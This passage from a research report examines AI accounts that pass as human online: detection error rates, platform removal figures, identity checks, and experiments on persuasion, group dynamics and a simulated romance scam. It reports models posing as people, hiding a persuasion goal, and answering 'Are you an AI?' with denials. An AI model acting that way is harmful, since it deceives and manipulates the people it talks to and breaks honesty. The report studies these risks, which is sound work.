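share of flags that are right = (hit rate × b) / (hit rate × b + false-alarm rate × (1 − b))

The table applies this to four cases, each with one million accounts. The last uses TRACE-Bot's results on fox8.

| AI share | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | AI accounts flagged | Humans flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
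| 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 90,000 | 45,000 | 67% |
| 1% | 98.7% | 1.75% | 9,870 | 17,325 | 36% |

A platform can cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% by raising the detector's threshold, which makes its flags far more reliable but lowers the hit rate. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, a detector needs an AUC of about 0.98 to catch 90% of AI accounts with 5% false alarms, and about 0.999 to do so with 0.1%. At an AUC of 0.989, the best result for whole fox8 accounts, a threshold that allows only 0.1% false alarms would catch a little over half of the AI accounts.

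Researchers also need many human accounts to show that false alarms are this rare. TRACE-Bot's fox8 test had only 228, so even if it had flagged none of them, the true rate could have been as high as 1.3%.

Trokhymovych and colleagues write that nobody should use their detector to ban accounts automatically and that a person should review any punishment. That is sensible, but it would mean 58,500 reviews in the first example, and reviewers judging from the text alone might not do much better than guessing.

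### What the platforms report

Meta acted against 692 million fake accounts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth (Meta, 2026). In a submission to a British parliamentary committee, Meta (2026) reported a recent high of 1.4 billion in the last quarter of 2024 and a low of 687 million in the second quarter of 2025.

The number of fake accounts TikTok removes each quarter also varies widely. It was 118.6 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*, and 147.7 million in the fourth, according to Arab News' *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA* (2026). Diplomat Nepal (2026) reports that it fell 42% to 86.3 million in the first quarter of 2026.

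LinkedIn counts the accounts it catches by stage. Fraud Blocker, a company that sells protection against fake clicks, reproduces LinkedIn's figures for the first half of 2025. LinkedIn stopped 61.2 million accounts at registration, restricted 22.2 million before anyone had reported them, and removed about 386,000 after users reported them. Registration therefore accounted for nearly three quarters of the total, and user reports for less than half a percent.

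Social Media Today (2026) reports that LinkedIn detected 46% more inauthentic activity in the EU in the first half of 2026 than in the previous half-year. The number of active EU users grew by only about 2.5%, so user growth doesn't explain the rise. Fake activity may have increased, or LinkedIn may have looked harder for it, since it was also taking action against automated comments.

According to a Surfshark tally of transparency reports, reposted by Mr Branding (2026), X removed an average of 671 million fake accounts a year. That average may not reflect current removals, because the same tally gives an average of 4.5 billion a year for Facebook, whereas Meta's quarterly figures for 2025 add up to about 3.5 billion.

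Reddit's figures mostly concern posts and views. PPC Land's *Reddit at 21* (2026) reports that Reddit's software prevents 23 million views of spam a day. The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) reports that volunteer moderators still made more than 52% of all removals of posts and comments in the second half of 2025.

### Why removals aren't a detection rate

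No platform can calculate what share of its AI accounts it catches, because none knows how many it has. A rise in removals can mean better detection or more fake accounts. In early 2025, Facebook's removals of fake accounts fell from 1 billion in one quarter to 687 million in the next, while Meta estimated that the share of fake accounts among monthly users rose from 3% to 4%. In the last quarter of 2025, removals and the estimated share both rose.

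The same operator can also add to the count many times by opening a new account after each removal. A marketer quoted by The Star expects Reddit to remove some of her clients' material and keeps posting more to make up for it. If others do the same, stricter enforcement could increase removals without reducing the promotion users see.

Meta told the British committee that it had detected 99.9% of the fake accounts it acted against before any user reported them. This rate leaves out fake accounts that nobody finds or reports, so it doesn't show what share of all fake accounts Meta catches. If a platform had a million fake accounts, found 999 itself and removed one more after a user reported it, its rate would also be 99.9%, though it had caught only one fake account in a thousand. In the quarter when it reported this rate, Meta estimated that fake accounts made up about 5% of Facebook's daily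 active people.

Outsiders can measure what share of fake accounts a platform catches when they know in advance which accounts are fake. NATO StratCom COE comes closest to this by buying fake engagement each year. In its sixth test, it found that X had removed about half of the fake accounts and interactions the centre had identified, a notable improvement on earlier years. Those accounts existed to supply likes and views, so the result may not apply to accounts that hold conversations.

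The rate of false alarms is also hard to determine from these figures. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports that about 91% of enforcement on Facebook and 92% on Instagram was correct at the end of June 2026. These averages cover every policy, including those on nudity and violence, so the share of wrongly removed accounts could be much higher or lower.

### Why "fake" doesn't mean AI

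Meta's definition of a fake account includes a personal profile made for a business or a pet. Many other fake accounts belong to spammers, and an account that Facebook deletes minutes after sign-up may never have posted anything. Tech Newsday's *LinkedIn sues ProAPIs for using one million fake accounts* (2025) reports that LinkedIn accused a company of creating about a million accounts to copy information from members' profiles. Such accounts have to look like they belong to members, but they don't need to talk to anyone.

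Organised political campaigns account for a tiny part of the totals. Meta told the committee that it had disrupted six networks in the first half of 2026, with about 1,450 Facebook accounts between them. Scams account for more. Meta removed 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres during 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Neither figure shows how many of the accounts used AI to write.

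Removal figures can also leave out AI persona accounts that a platform doesn't regard as fake. For example, a person might register with her real name and photograph but let a model invent her opinions and answer her messages. Platforms could count such accounts only if they knew whether a person or a model wrote the posts.

### Proof that an account holder is human

Some platforms now ask for evidence that a person runs an account instead of trying to recognise AI from its writing. As of 2026, Reddit requires accounts that look automated to verify that a human is behind them, Engadget reports. Reddit labels accounts that openly use permitted automation. It allows a person to post from one such account but bans using scripts or AI to create accounts, including the dozens or hundreds a network would need.

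False alarms do less harm if a platform asks only suspicious accounts to complete a check, instead of banning them. In the example with a 5% false-alarm rate, the platform would ask 49,500 real people to complete the check in order to challenge 9,000 AI accounts. Most of those people could presumably pass, but if one in twenty gave up or couldn't complete it, about 2,500 would still lose their accounts.

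A check such as a puzzle or a tap on a phone's fingerprint sensor is evidence that somebody was present at that moment, though AI can now solve many puzzles. A passport check can also show who the person is. Neither kind of check stops one person from verifying fifty accounts unless the checking service can recognise someone who comes back.

A service has to keep something about a person to recognise them when they return, such as a document number or a code calculated from their face. Checks that are better at stopping duplicate accounts therefore make privacy harder to protect. A separate company can do the checking and tell the platform only that a user has passed, so the platform never sees the user's passport. Users then have to trust that company, and a leak could connect real names to anonymous accounts. Someone who writes about abuse at home or criticises a government may decide not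 to post at all.

Identity checks can also exclude real people. Some people have no passport or recent smartphone, and a face scan may not work for someone with a facial disfigurement. A refugee may have documents that the service doesn't accept. Platforms can reduce this problem by offering several kinds of check, but an operator of fake accounts can then choose whichever is easiest to cheat.

Verification probably limits large networks more than any other measure. Surfshark found fake accounts on sale for as little as 8 cents, and accounts that each required a different real person would cost more. An operator with a thousand accounts, like the one in Malaysia, would have to recruit a thousand people, buy verified accounts from them or find a flaw in the check. Verification would slow down a cheap spam campaign more than a well-funded one.

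A verified person can still post AI text because the check happens once and the writing comes afterwards. The dating-app studio in China employed real people to make video calls, and they could have passed a check for the personas that Claude ran. Monthly checks would show that a person still had access to the account, but not who wrote the messages in between. Someone with a single account who lets a model write every reply can pass honestly, because the account holder is human.

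## What happens to people while they are deceived

An AI account that passes as human may change readers' opinions, alter how a group works together, or win enough trust to take someone's money. In many experiments on these effects, participants knew or guessed they were dealing with a machine, so the results don't always show what effect the deception itself has.

### How far AI can change opinions

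*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with unusually persuasive people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table shows how much further participants moved towards the persuader's side than people who had chatted about a non-political topic.

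| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human message length and speed | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | about 13.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Without limits, it sent an average of 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to send 54. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, but only about 12 under the limits. Across all the human and AI conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up.

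Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a study of 19 models and 76,977 participants. Training and prompts that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate.

The 2026 experiments varied who wrote the messages, not what participants believed about the writer, so they can't show whether a disguise helps. They do suggest that a disguise has a drawback. An AI persona account in a private chat has to write short, slow messages, because a stranger who sends 300 words in under a second is obviously not typing. In the experiment, the AI lost about 4 of its 14 points when it wrote this way, though it still did as well as the coached debaters. The loss may be smaller on a forum, where long comments that arrive after a delay are normal. The accounts in the Zurich experiment on Reddit posted about 226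 words at a time and still looked like other users.

Most of the effect of a single conversation wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. However, an account that talks to someone every week could renew the effect.

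These numbers also come from conditions that favoured persuasion. The debaters had chosen the policy positions they expected to argue most persuasively, and participants were paid to stay in the conversation. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), an experiment with 266 people on debating controversial topics with an opinionated LLM, participants' opinions barely changed.

### Whether hiding the AI adds anything

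To isolate the effect of deception, researchers have to give everyone the same AI and vary only what they say it is. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment with 955 people who believed a conspiracy theory or another claim that experts reject. GPT-4o argued against the belief over two rounds of chat. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an "expert".

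Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, with no detectable difference when GPT-4o was labelled an "expert" or prompted to write more like a person. In the "expert" group, 45% of people later wrote something showing that they had taken the expert for a human, while 21% suspected an AI. The rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out the people who suspected an AI didn't change the result. But the label implied expertise as well as a human, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have responded to an apparently ordinary stranger.

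A later experiment found that a human label did help a chatbot persuade people. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited people with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine to discuss a conspiracy theory they believed. Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the theory for three rounds. The researchers introduced it either as an AI or as a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Compared with a control group, confidence in the theory fell by 7.9 points under the AI label and 13.8 points under the human one. Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral.

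The difference of 5.9 points may be too large, because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people, about a third of the human-label group, who had doubted that their partner was human. About 180 remained. If the excluded people had changed their minds no more than the control group, the human label's advantage would shrink to about 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. If they had changed their minds as much as people who knew they were talking to an AI, the advantage would be about 4 points.

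The higher figure is still informative for an operator because it describes the people who were actually fooled. But those people may already have been easier to persuade. The AI-label group included similar people, but it also still included more sceptical ones.

Ballot and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Boissin's because health is more personal and because people have become warier of AI. Both explanations are plausible, but neither experiment tested them.

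Some studies find no advantage in seeming human. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes and learned only afterwards which they had faced. About three quarters of those who had faced GPT-4 recognised it as an AI, while those who had faced a human were right only 52% of the time (a d′ of roughly 0.7). Participants who thought they had faced an AI moved further towards their opponent's side than those who thought they had faced a human. This is only a correlation, and good arguments may have made people suspect an AI.

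GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it had basic facts about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. The researchers first reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with these facts than without them. In 2026, they corrected a calculation error and withdrew that claim because the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). This fits the Zurich experiment, in which profiling users made little or no difference.

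Similar evidence suggests that the source of a written message matters little. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), people read policy messages that were labelled as coming from an AI, labelled as coming from a human, or unlabelled. The AI label didn't make the messages less persuasive, though it described the source flatteringly as an "expert AI model" trained in US policy.

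What people think of a particular AI can matter more. According to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a chatbot persuades people less if they think it is politically biased. An account posing as a person avoids any bad reputation AI has, but readers may think the invented person is biased too.

### Hiding the purpose

An AI persona account usually hides its purpose as well as the fact that it is an AI, and hiding the purpose may matter more. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which had instructions to persuade them and not to reveal this goal.

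Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. The label gave people almost no new information, because 98 to 99% in every group said they had talked to an AI. The experiment therefore can't show what would have happened if they had believed it was human. It does show that an AI can change opinions without passing as a person, at least on issues selected because earlier participants had been easy to persuade on them.

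When the label also displayed the model's instructions, including the one to conceal its goal, the shift halved to 6.3 points. The researchers had introduced the chat to everyone as outreach from a campaign, so even the people who didn't see the instructions had some idea of its purpose. Someone who gets a reply from an apparently ordinary user has no such hint, so hiding the purpose could be more effective on social media than it was in this study, although nobody has tested this.

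A model that passes as human can also invent personal experiences. This could make it much more persuasive, but evidence from human persuaders gives little support for that. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, people who said they relied on stories, shared values or careful listening were no more persuasive than those who said they relied on facts. However, these persuaders chose their own approach and presumably told mostly true stories. The Zurich experiment doesn't settle the question either, because it had no comparison group of AI comments without invented experiences.

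On ordinary political questions, the arguments seem to account for most of the persuasive effect, whether or not people know that an AI wrote them. On health questions, believing that the conversation partner is human may increase the effect by a few points.

### Hidden AI teammates

Yan and colleagues told nobody in their three-person chats that a teammate might be AI, and participants could hardly tell. Their December 2025 paper, with 905 participants, examined how "supportive" and "contrarian" AI agents affected the group.

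After the chat, participants filled in a questionnaire on psychological safety, which is the feeling that one can speak up or make a mistake in a group without being punished for it. Two raters, who didn't know which groups contained AI, scored the quality of each discussion. The table compares groups containing AI with all-human groups, in standard deviations:

| Group | Psychological safety | Discussion quality |
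|---|---|---|
| Two people, one contrarian AI | −0.67 | −0.86 |
| Two people, one supportive AI | No significant change | +0.59 |
| One person, two contrarian AIs | −0.88 | No significant change |
| One person, two supportive AIs | No significant change | No significant change |

The average person with a contrarian AI teammate felt less safe than about three quarters of people in all-human groups. This fall of 0.67 standard deviations is large for a ten-minute chat with a stranger.

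The contrarian agents also had a benefit. When ranking items for surviving a plane crash, people with one contrarian AI teammate improved their own rankings more than people in all-human groups did, perhaps because even unpleasant disagreement can make someone reconsider a bad answer.

The discussion quality scores need some caution because the raters scored the whole transcript, presumably including the AI's messages. A supportive agent that summarised everyone's ideas could raise the score without changing how the people behaved. The safety scores don't have this problem because they came from the participants.

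Yan and colleagues report that the effects remained after they accounted for how well each participant had identified the AI. The effect on psychological safety varied somewhat with this ability, while the effect on discussion quality did not. People felt safer with supportive agents than with contrarian ones regardless of how well they had identified them. This measure of ability is rough, though, because each person gave only two verdicts.

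The experiment shows that a hidden AI can change the mood of a group, but not that hiding it makes the change larger. Telling some groups which teammate was AI would have made a better test, because people who know that criticism comes from software might mind it less, or might dismiss it. A group with a contrarian human would also have been useful, because people may dislike being contradicted whether a human or an AI does it.

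### A group with more and more AI members

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how the share of AI members affects what a group agrees on. They recruited 127 people from Chinese universities. In each group of 24, members saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of simple shapes, and described it in one sentence. For 40 rounds, software paired members at random and showed each the other's sentence. They earned more if the two sentences were similar. Over time, a group could settle on a common description.

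The participants were only partly deceived. The researchers told them that any partner might be an AI and that their group might have none, but not how many it had. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| AI share of the group | Number of people | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 12 | 0.59 |
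| 75% | 6 | 0.73 |

A few agents seemed to help people agree, a moderate number made agreement harder, and a large majority produced strong agreement again. But the group's vocabulary, which included words like "rabbit" and "sit" when there were few agents, consisted mostly of words like "triangle" and "square" when agents made up 75% of the group.

When the researchers later showed participants some of their exchanges, the participants were generally less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it. This reluctance disappeared in the group with 75% agents, yet people in that group agreed less with the final description than those in the group with the fewest agents. They had apparently gone along with the majority without being convinced, which made sense because they earned more by matching it.

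Judging by the numbers of participants, each AI share was tested on only one group. Its members influenced one another for 40 rounds, so a single stubborn person could have affected the whole result. In another group with 33.3% agents, which used a smaller version of the model, similarity was 0.73 instead of 0.53. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the weaker model, but two groups with the same model might also differ by that much. Researchers would need to test many more groups before anyone could rely on the percentages at which the agents' effect changes from help to disruption to takeover.

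### How many personas could fake a consensus

The experiment is relevant to a warning by Schroeder and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, about what a large number of coordinated accounts could do. They described a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that keep the same identities over time, pursue a shared goal in varied words, adapt to people's reactions, need little supervision and can work across platforms.

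Their central argument is that readers trust an opinion far more than they should when they mistake one operator's personas for separate people who agree. People judge an opinion partly by how many others hold it, which is reasonable if the others reached it separately. If 100 people make independent estimates of the same quantity, the error of their average is typically a tenth of one person's error. But 100 personas run by one operator only repeat that operator's view in different styles.

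A small number of AI accounts may be enough to make an evenly divided discussion look one-sided. If 30 real people in a thread support a plan and 30 oppose it, adding 20 AI accounts to one side makes the split look like 50 to 30. The accounts could do the same in several communities that rarely talk to each other, using the slang of each, so that people with different politics seem to be reaching the same view. They could also like one another's posts, which might lead a platform to show those posts to more people.

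Swarms depend on deception, because twenty bots can pass for twenty citizens only if they aren't labelled. A good argument, by contrast, can persuade even someone who knows that a machine wrote it. Each participant in the persuasion experiments above talked to only one partner, so the results provide little evidence about swarms.

Schroeder and colleagues call the resulting harms conditional claims that "may materialize". The evidence is much better for the early steps of the argument than for the later ones:

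| Step in the argument | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| One operator runs many accounts | Observed, for example in the fox8 network of 1,140 accounts |
| People take the accounts for humans | Tested with single accounts and small groups |
| The accounts adapt and coordinate with little supervision | No clear evidence of it in real operations at scale, as of October 2026 |
| People follow a majority that includes AI | Tested by Chen and colleagues for descriptions of a shape, with payment for matching |
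| People change political opinions because of a hidden AI majority | Forecast |
| Elections or trust in institutions suffer | Forecast |

The Internet Research Agency's 2016 Russian influence operation on Twitter, which was run by people, gives a reason for doubt. Researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and 1% of users saw 70% of the operation's content. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the operation also aimed to sow distrust, and that AI removes limits on cost and speed that human operators face. But lower costs don't guarantee an audience, and several of the AI networks that companies have uncovered produced plenty of text and reached almost nobody.

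Swarms could also harm people without persuading anyone. Schroeder and colleagues describe thousands of personas abusing a journalist or politician, adapting to each reply and appearing to be a spontaneous public reaction. The target might withdraw from public life before anyone discovered that the critics were fake. This is also a forecast, but it may be easier than changing an election because only the target has to believe the crowd is real.

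A later paper on Africa, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026), describes swarms as a "plausible near-future escalation". It recommends that researchers define measurable signs of them, such as how long accounts persist and how they divide tasks. Without these, researchers would find it hard to tell a swarm in this sense from a person posting from many accounts with a model's help.

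### Trust and a simulated romance scam

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* describes the clearest case of full deception. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues simulated part of a romance-baiting scam. In these scams, the scammer builds a friendship or romance by text over weeks, then steers the victim towards a fake investment.

Participants exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. They thought the study was about online relationships and that both partners were people. One was an AI agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. It posed as a freelance software engineer in Mumbai or a social media consultant in Delhi, and kept the friendship platonic. It split long replies into short bursts, added small typos, went offline at night and sometimes restarted conversations that had gone quiet. The other partner was a university employee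 who had six hours' training and similar instructions.

The 22 people who finished the week reported more emotional trust in the AI and a stronger connection with it. Their overall trust score was also higher for the AI (p = 0.007), but their ratings of how reliable each partner seemed did not differ significantly. Participants sent the AI 70 to 80% of all their messages, and one called the conversations "almost addictive".

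On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. 46% did so for the AI and 18% for the human, or 10 and 4 of the 22 participants. This result is less firm than the one on trust, for two reasons. On a simple paired test, the difference is statistically significant only if all four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI. The partners also recommended different kinds of app, a productivity app from the AI and a puzzle app from the human.

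The human partners were also a weak comparison. They did this as part of their normal jobs, while real scammers have months of practice, and many face violence if they miss their targets. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. An AI that is always attentive might still have an advantage over a tired person handling dozens of chats, but this experiment can't show how large.

When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. By the formula for paired comparisons, that is a d′ of about 1.9, far higher than in Yan and colleagues' chats. Hindsight probably made it easier, as the researchers suggest, because people reinterpreted odd moments from the week that they had explained away at the time, when they had no reason to connect them. For example, the AI had forgotten one participant's name and apologised for being forgetful,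 and the participant had accepted the excuse.

Asking the AI directly wouldn't have helped. The researchers tested models from three companies running the same persona, asking each model questions such as "Are you an AI?" 20 times each. None of the replies disclosed that they came from an AI.

### What real fraud adds

The researchers also interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds, most of them trafficking survivors. From late 2024 onwards, they asked 34 of these people about AI, and all 34 said that ChatGPT was part of daily work. Workers pasted in a victim's messages and asked for a reply, a translation or a more polished tone. In one compound division of about 300 people, 87% did the kind of scripted chatting that a model could take over.

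Nobody reported a scam that AI ran from start to finish. According to the insiders, coerced workers still cost less than a model, and senior staff handled the final stage, when the victim hands over money. A typical victim would therefore have dealt with a human scammer who used AI to write.

It is impossible to say how much money people lose because of AI persona accounts. Totals for romance and investment scams include frauds that people ran without AI and frauds in which AI only translated. Even a total limited to scams that involved AI would be too high, since many victims would have lost the money to a human scammer anyway.

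The best controlled evidence on money comes from an experiment with donations to a real charity. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a chat. Those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21 pence more than a control group, while those who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The experiment shows that AI can influence what people do with real money as well as what they say, though giving away part of a bonus is very different from sending one's savings to a stranger.

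Emotional harm is even harder to measure. Victims of romance-baiting scams can suffer lasting trauma, but nobody has determined how much AI contributes to it, or to the financial losses. The week-long experiment recorded no cases of distress, but the researchers had kept it short partly to prevent strong attachments. They also excluded people at risk of severe distress, who may be among those such an account would hurt most.

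### Benefits that may not need deception

One participant in that experiment said that the AI partner "made me feel heard and understood". This is a real benefit, at least while it lasts, but some of it may depend on not knowing that the partner is an AI. Boissin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, who found that AI can help people feel heard but that an AI label weakens the effect. An openly labelled AI may therefore still provide some of the benefit.

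Other benefits seem to need little or no deception. In the Thanksgiving discussions run by Chakraborty and colleagues, AI agents without a human persona reduced the share of posters who got no reply almost as much as agents with one, and the consent form had warned everyone that AI might take part. Chatbots also reduced belief in conspiracy theories among people who knew they were talking to a chatbot. In Ballot and colleagues' experiment, 12% of people who knew they were talking to an AI came to doubt their theory, compared with 18% of those who believed they were talking to a human, a difference that could be due to chance.

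Of the benefits people get while deceived, friendship is the hardest to provide without the deception. One participant briefly suspected they were talking to an AI and asked about it, but came to believe it was a programmer who worked from home, got bored and missed his parents. An honest chatbot could have been just as kind, but it couldn't have offered the company of someone the participant believed was human.

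## What suspicion, labels and discovery do

People who have heard about hidden AI accounts may start mistaking real people for AI, as participants in the three-person chats did with 28% of their human teammates. Disclosure labels could in principle prevent these mistakes, but they also have drawbacks.

### Why people see too many bots

In *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* (2023), Yan, Yang and colleagues at Indiana University asked 964 people what share of social media accounts were bots. (A different team ran the teammate experiments.) The average answer was 31.9%. Participants then labelled 20 real Twitter profiles, half of them bot-like, as human or bot, without learning whether they were right. Their average estimate afterwards rose to 37.8%.

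The researchers consider both figures too high. Twitter had put spam and false accounts at 5%, Elon Musk had said up to 20%, and an academic estimate for 2017 was 9 to 15%. The comparison is loose because these three numbers cover only Twitter and people define "bot" differently. The rise in estimates is also hard to interpret. Half of the profiles in the task were bots, so anyone who took them for a fair sample had a reason to raise their estimate, and the study had no comparison group that answered the questions twice without seeing profiles.

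Participants also thought bots influenced other people more than themselves. On a five-point scale, they rated the influence on average users at 3.1 and on themselves at 2.0, and both ratings rose after the task. Some may have been right, since they were recruited on Mechanical Turk, which attracts people with above-average digital skills. But psychologists find the same gap with many kinds of media, including among people with no special skills.

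Overestimating the number of bots leads to false accusations. Suppose a clue, such as a username ending in a string of digits, is three times as common among bots as among people. If 10% of accounts are bots, an account with that clue has a 25% chance of being one. Someone who believes that 32% are bots will put the chance at 59% and may well accuse the account's owner.

Political disagreement also leads people to dismiss their opponents' accounts as bots. Yan, Yang and colleagues cite earlier studies on this but didn't test it themselves. Their paper got new attention in October 2026 through a Ukrainian article, *Чому люди бачать ботів там, де їх немає* ("Why people see bots where there are none"). The article discusses an unproven story that Ukrainian strikes on data centres had silenced Russian bots. In it, Renée DiResta, a former research manager at the Stanford Internet Observatory,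 says the story appealed to people partly because it let them believe their political opponents weren't real.

People can avoid answering an argument by calling their opponent a bot. The accused can't do much to refute this, because an AI account would also claim to be human.

The task also made participants want tougher rules on bots. In the second experiment, the share of the 656 participants who favoured the strictest restrictions rose from 27.1% to 38.6% after they looked at 20 profiles. The researchers warn policymakers that such opinions can shift easily and accept that the effect may have been temporary.

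### Confidence and accuracy

Before the task, participants rated their ability to recognise bots at an average of 4.8 out of 7. Each extra point of confidence was associated with only about one percentage point more accuracy. After the task, average confidence fell to 4.2, and participants' confidence no longer had any detectable relation to their accuracy. People whose confidence had grown did slightly worse than the others.

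Mechanical Turk workers aren't a representative sample, so these ratings don't show how confident the general public is. But the weak link between confidence and accuracy also appears elsewhere. Confidence was unrelated to accuracy in the experiment with cropped faces, and 83% of the people who judged the mock Twitter profiles found the task easy although they were only guessing.

People have little chance to correct this in ordinary social media use. A user who decides that an account is a bot and blocks it almost never finds out who was behind it, so a wrong judgment feels the same as a right one.

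### Suspicion when nothing has a label

Readers may not trust AI-written text less if nothing makes them suspect AI. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 or the small model Gemma 3 rewrite six real LinkedIn posts from before 2020. Each of 214 participants rated the trustworthiness of one original and three rewritten posts, with no label or mention of AI. Ratings of the original and rewritten posts differed by 0.016 points on a five-point scale, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.13.

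Only after these ratings did the researchers ask which posts a human had written without AI:

| Post was | Judged AI | Judged human | Don't know | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten by AI | 276 (43%) | 275 (43%) | 91 (14%) | 642 |
| Human | 48 (22%) | 144 (67%) | 22 (10%) | 214 |

Readers' overall accuracy was 49.1%, which Joos and colleagues describe as near chance. But random answers in the same proportions would have been right only about 41% of the time, because AI had rewritten three quarters of the posts and some answers were "don't know". The table gives a d′ of about 0.6, so readers could tell the posts apart to some extent once asked. While rating the posts, they apparently either didn't use this ability or didn't hold AI rewriting against the author.

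The same ability would still produce many false accusations. In a feed where one post in ten had gone through an AI, a reader with these rates would correctly flag 43 out of 1,000 posts and wrongly flag about 200. (The readers in the experiment had the question put to them, so in an ordinary feed both numbers would probably be much smaller.)

One of the prompts told the model to add an idea that wasn't in the original post. Readers trusted these posts about 0.2 points more than posts the model had only refined, although the human author hadn't checked the added idea. Another prompt told the model not to sound like AI, but readers flagged the resulting posts slightly more often than the ones it had only refined.

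The study concerns people who used AI to polish their own posts, a much milder use than running an account for an invented person. But it shows that readers don't automatically punish AI text they haven't noticed.

Readers become more suspicious when they know AI tools are available. In January 2025, Møller, Romero and colleagues put a representative sample of 680 Americans into discussion groups of five (*The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, 2025). Some groups had a GPT-4o tool that could, for example, suggest replies or comment on drafts, and others had no AI. When asked later, participants suspected 13.8% of the other members of using AI assistance in the groups without AI, and 38 to 44% in the groups with it.

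The 13.8% is close to a false-alarm rate, since the rules also banned outside AI tools. People in the groups with higher figures may not have noticed anything in the text, because they all had a tool and could guess that the others did too.

People in all four kinds of group with AI gave more dislikes than people in the groups without it, and in two of the four they found the comments less informative. Either suspicion or the comments themselves could have caused this. Members who could chat with an AI assistant wrote an average of 29 words per comment, compared with 19 in the groups without AI, and many participants complained that AI text was generic. Separating the two explanations would require a group that wrongly believed its members had AI tools.

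### What a label changes

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues varied only the label. They had 1,601 Americans read a message that GPT-4o had written for one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. The messages moved readers an average of 9.7 points out of 100 towards the policy. Those who believed they were reading an AI's work moved about as far as anyone else:

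| Comparison | Difference in persuasion (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label against no label | +0.1 | −1.7 to 2.0 |
| AI label against human label | −1.0 | −2.9 to 0.8 |

The label also had no significant effect on how accurate people found the message or whether they would share it. The researchers could have missed a small effect, since the intervals include a loss of two or three points. Older readers, however, responded less well to the AI label than to the human one. Few people had firm opinions on the policies, which should have made it easier for a label to matter.

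Other experiments, mostly ones that asked about the person or organisation behind a text, found that labels lower trust. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants and found that disclosing AI use lowered trust in the person who disclosed it, even among readers who had already suspected it. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) adds that trust fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

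Separating judgements of the writer from judgements of the text mostly resolves the apparent contradiction. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes a study by Rae in which readers thought less of the qualifications and effort of writers labelled as using AI, but trusted the quality of the text just as much. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice labelled as AI somewhat less empathic and less reliable than the same advice labelled as human (by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation), but just as easy to understand. Advice labelled as coming from a human working with AI was rated no better than advice labelled as coming from AI alone.

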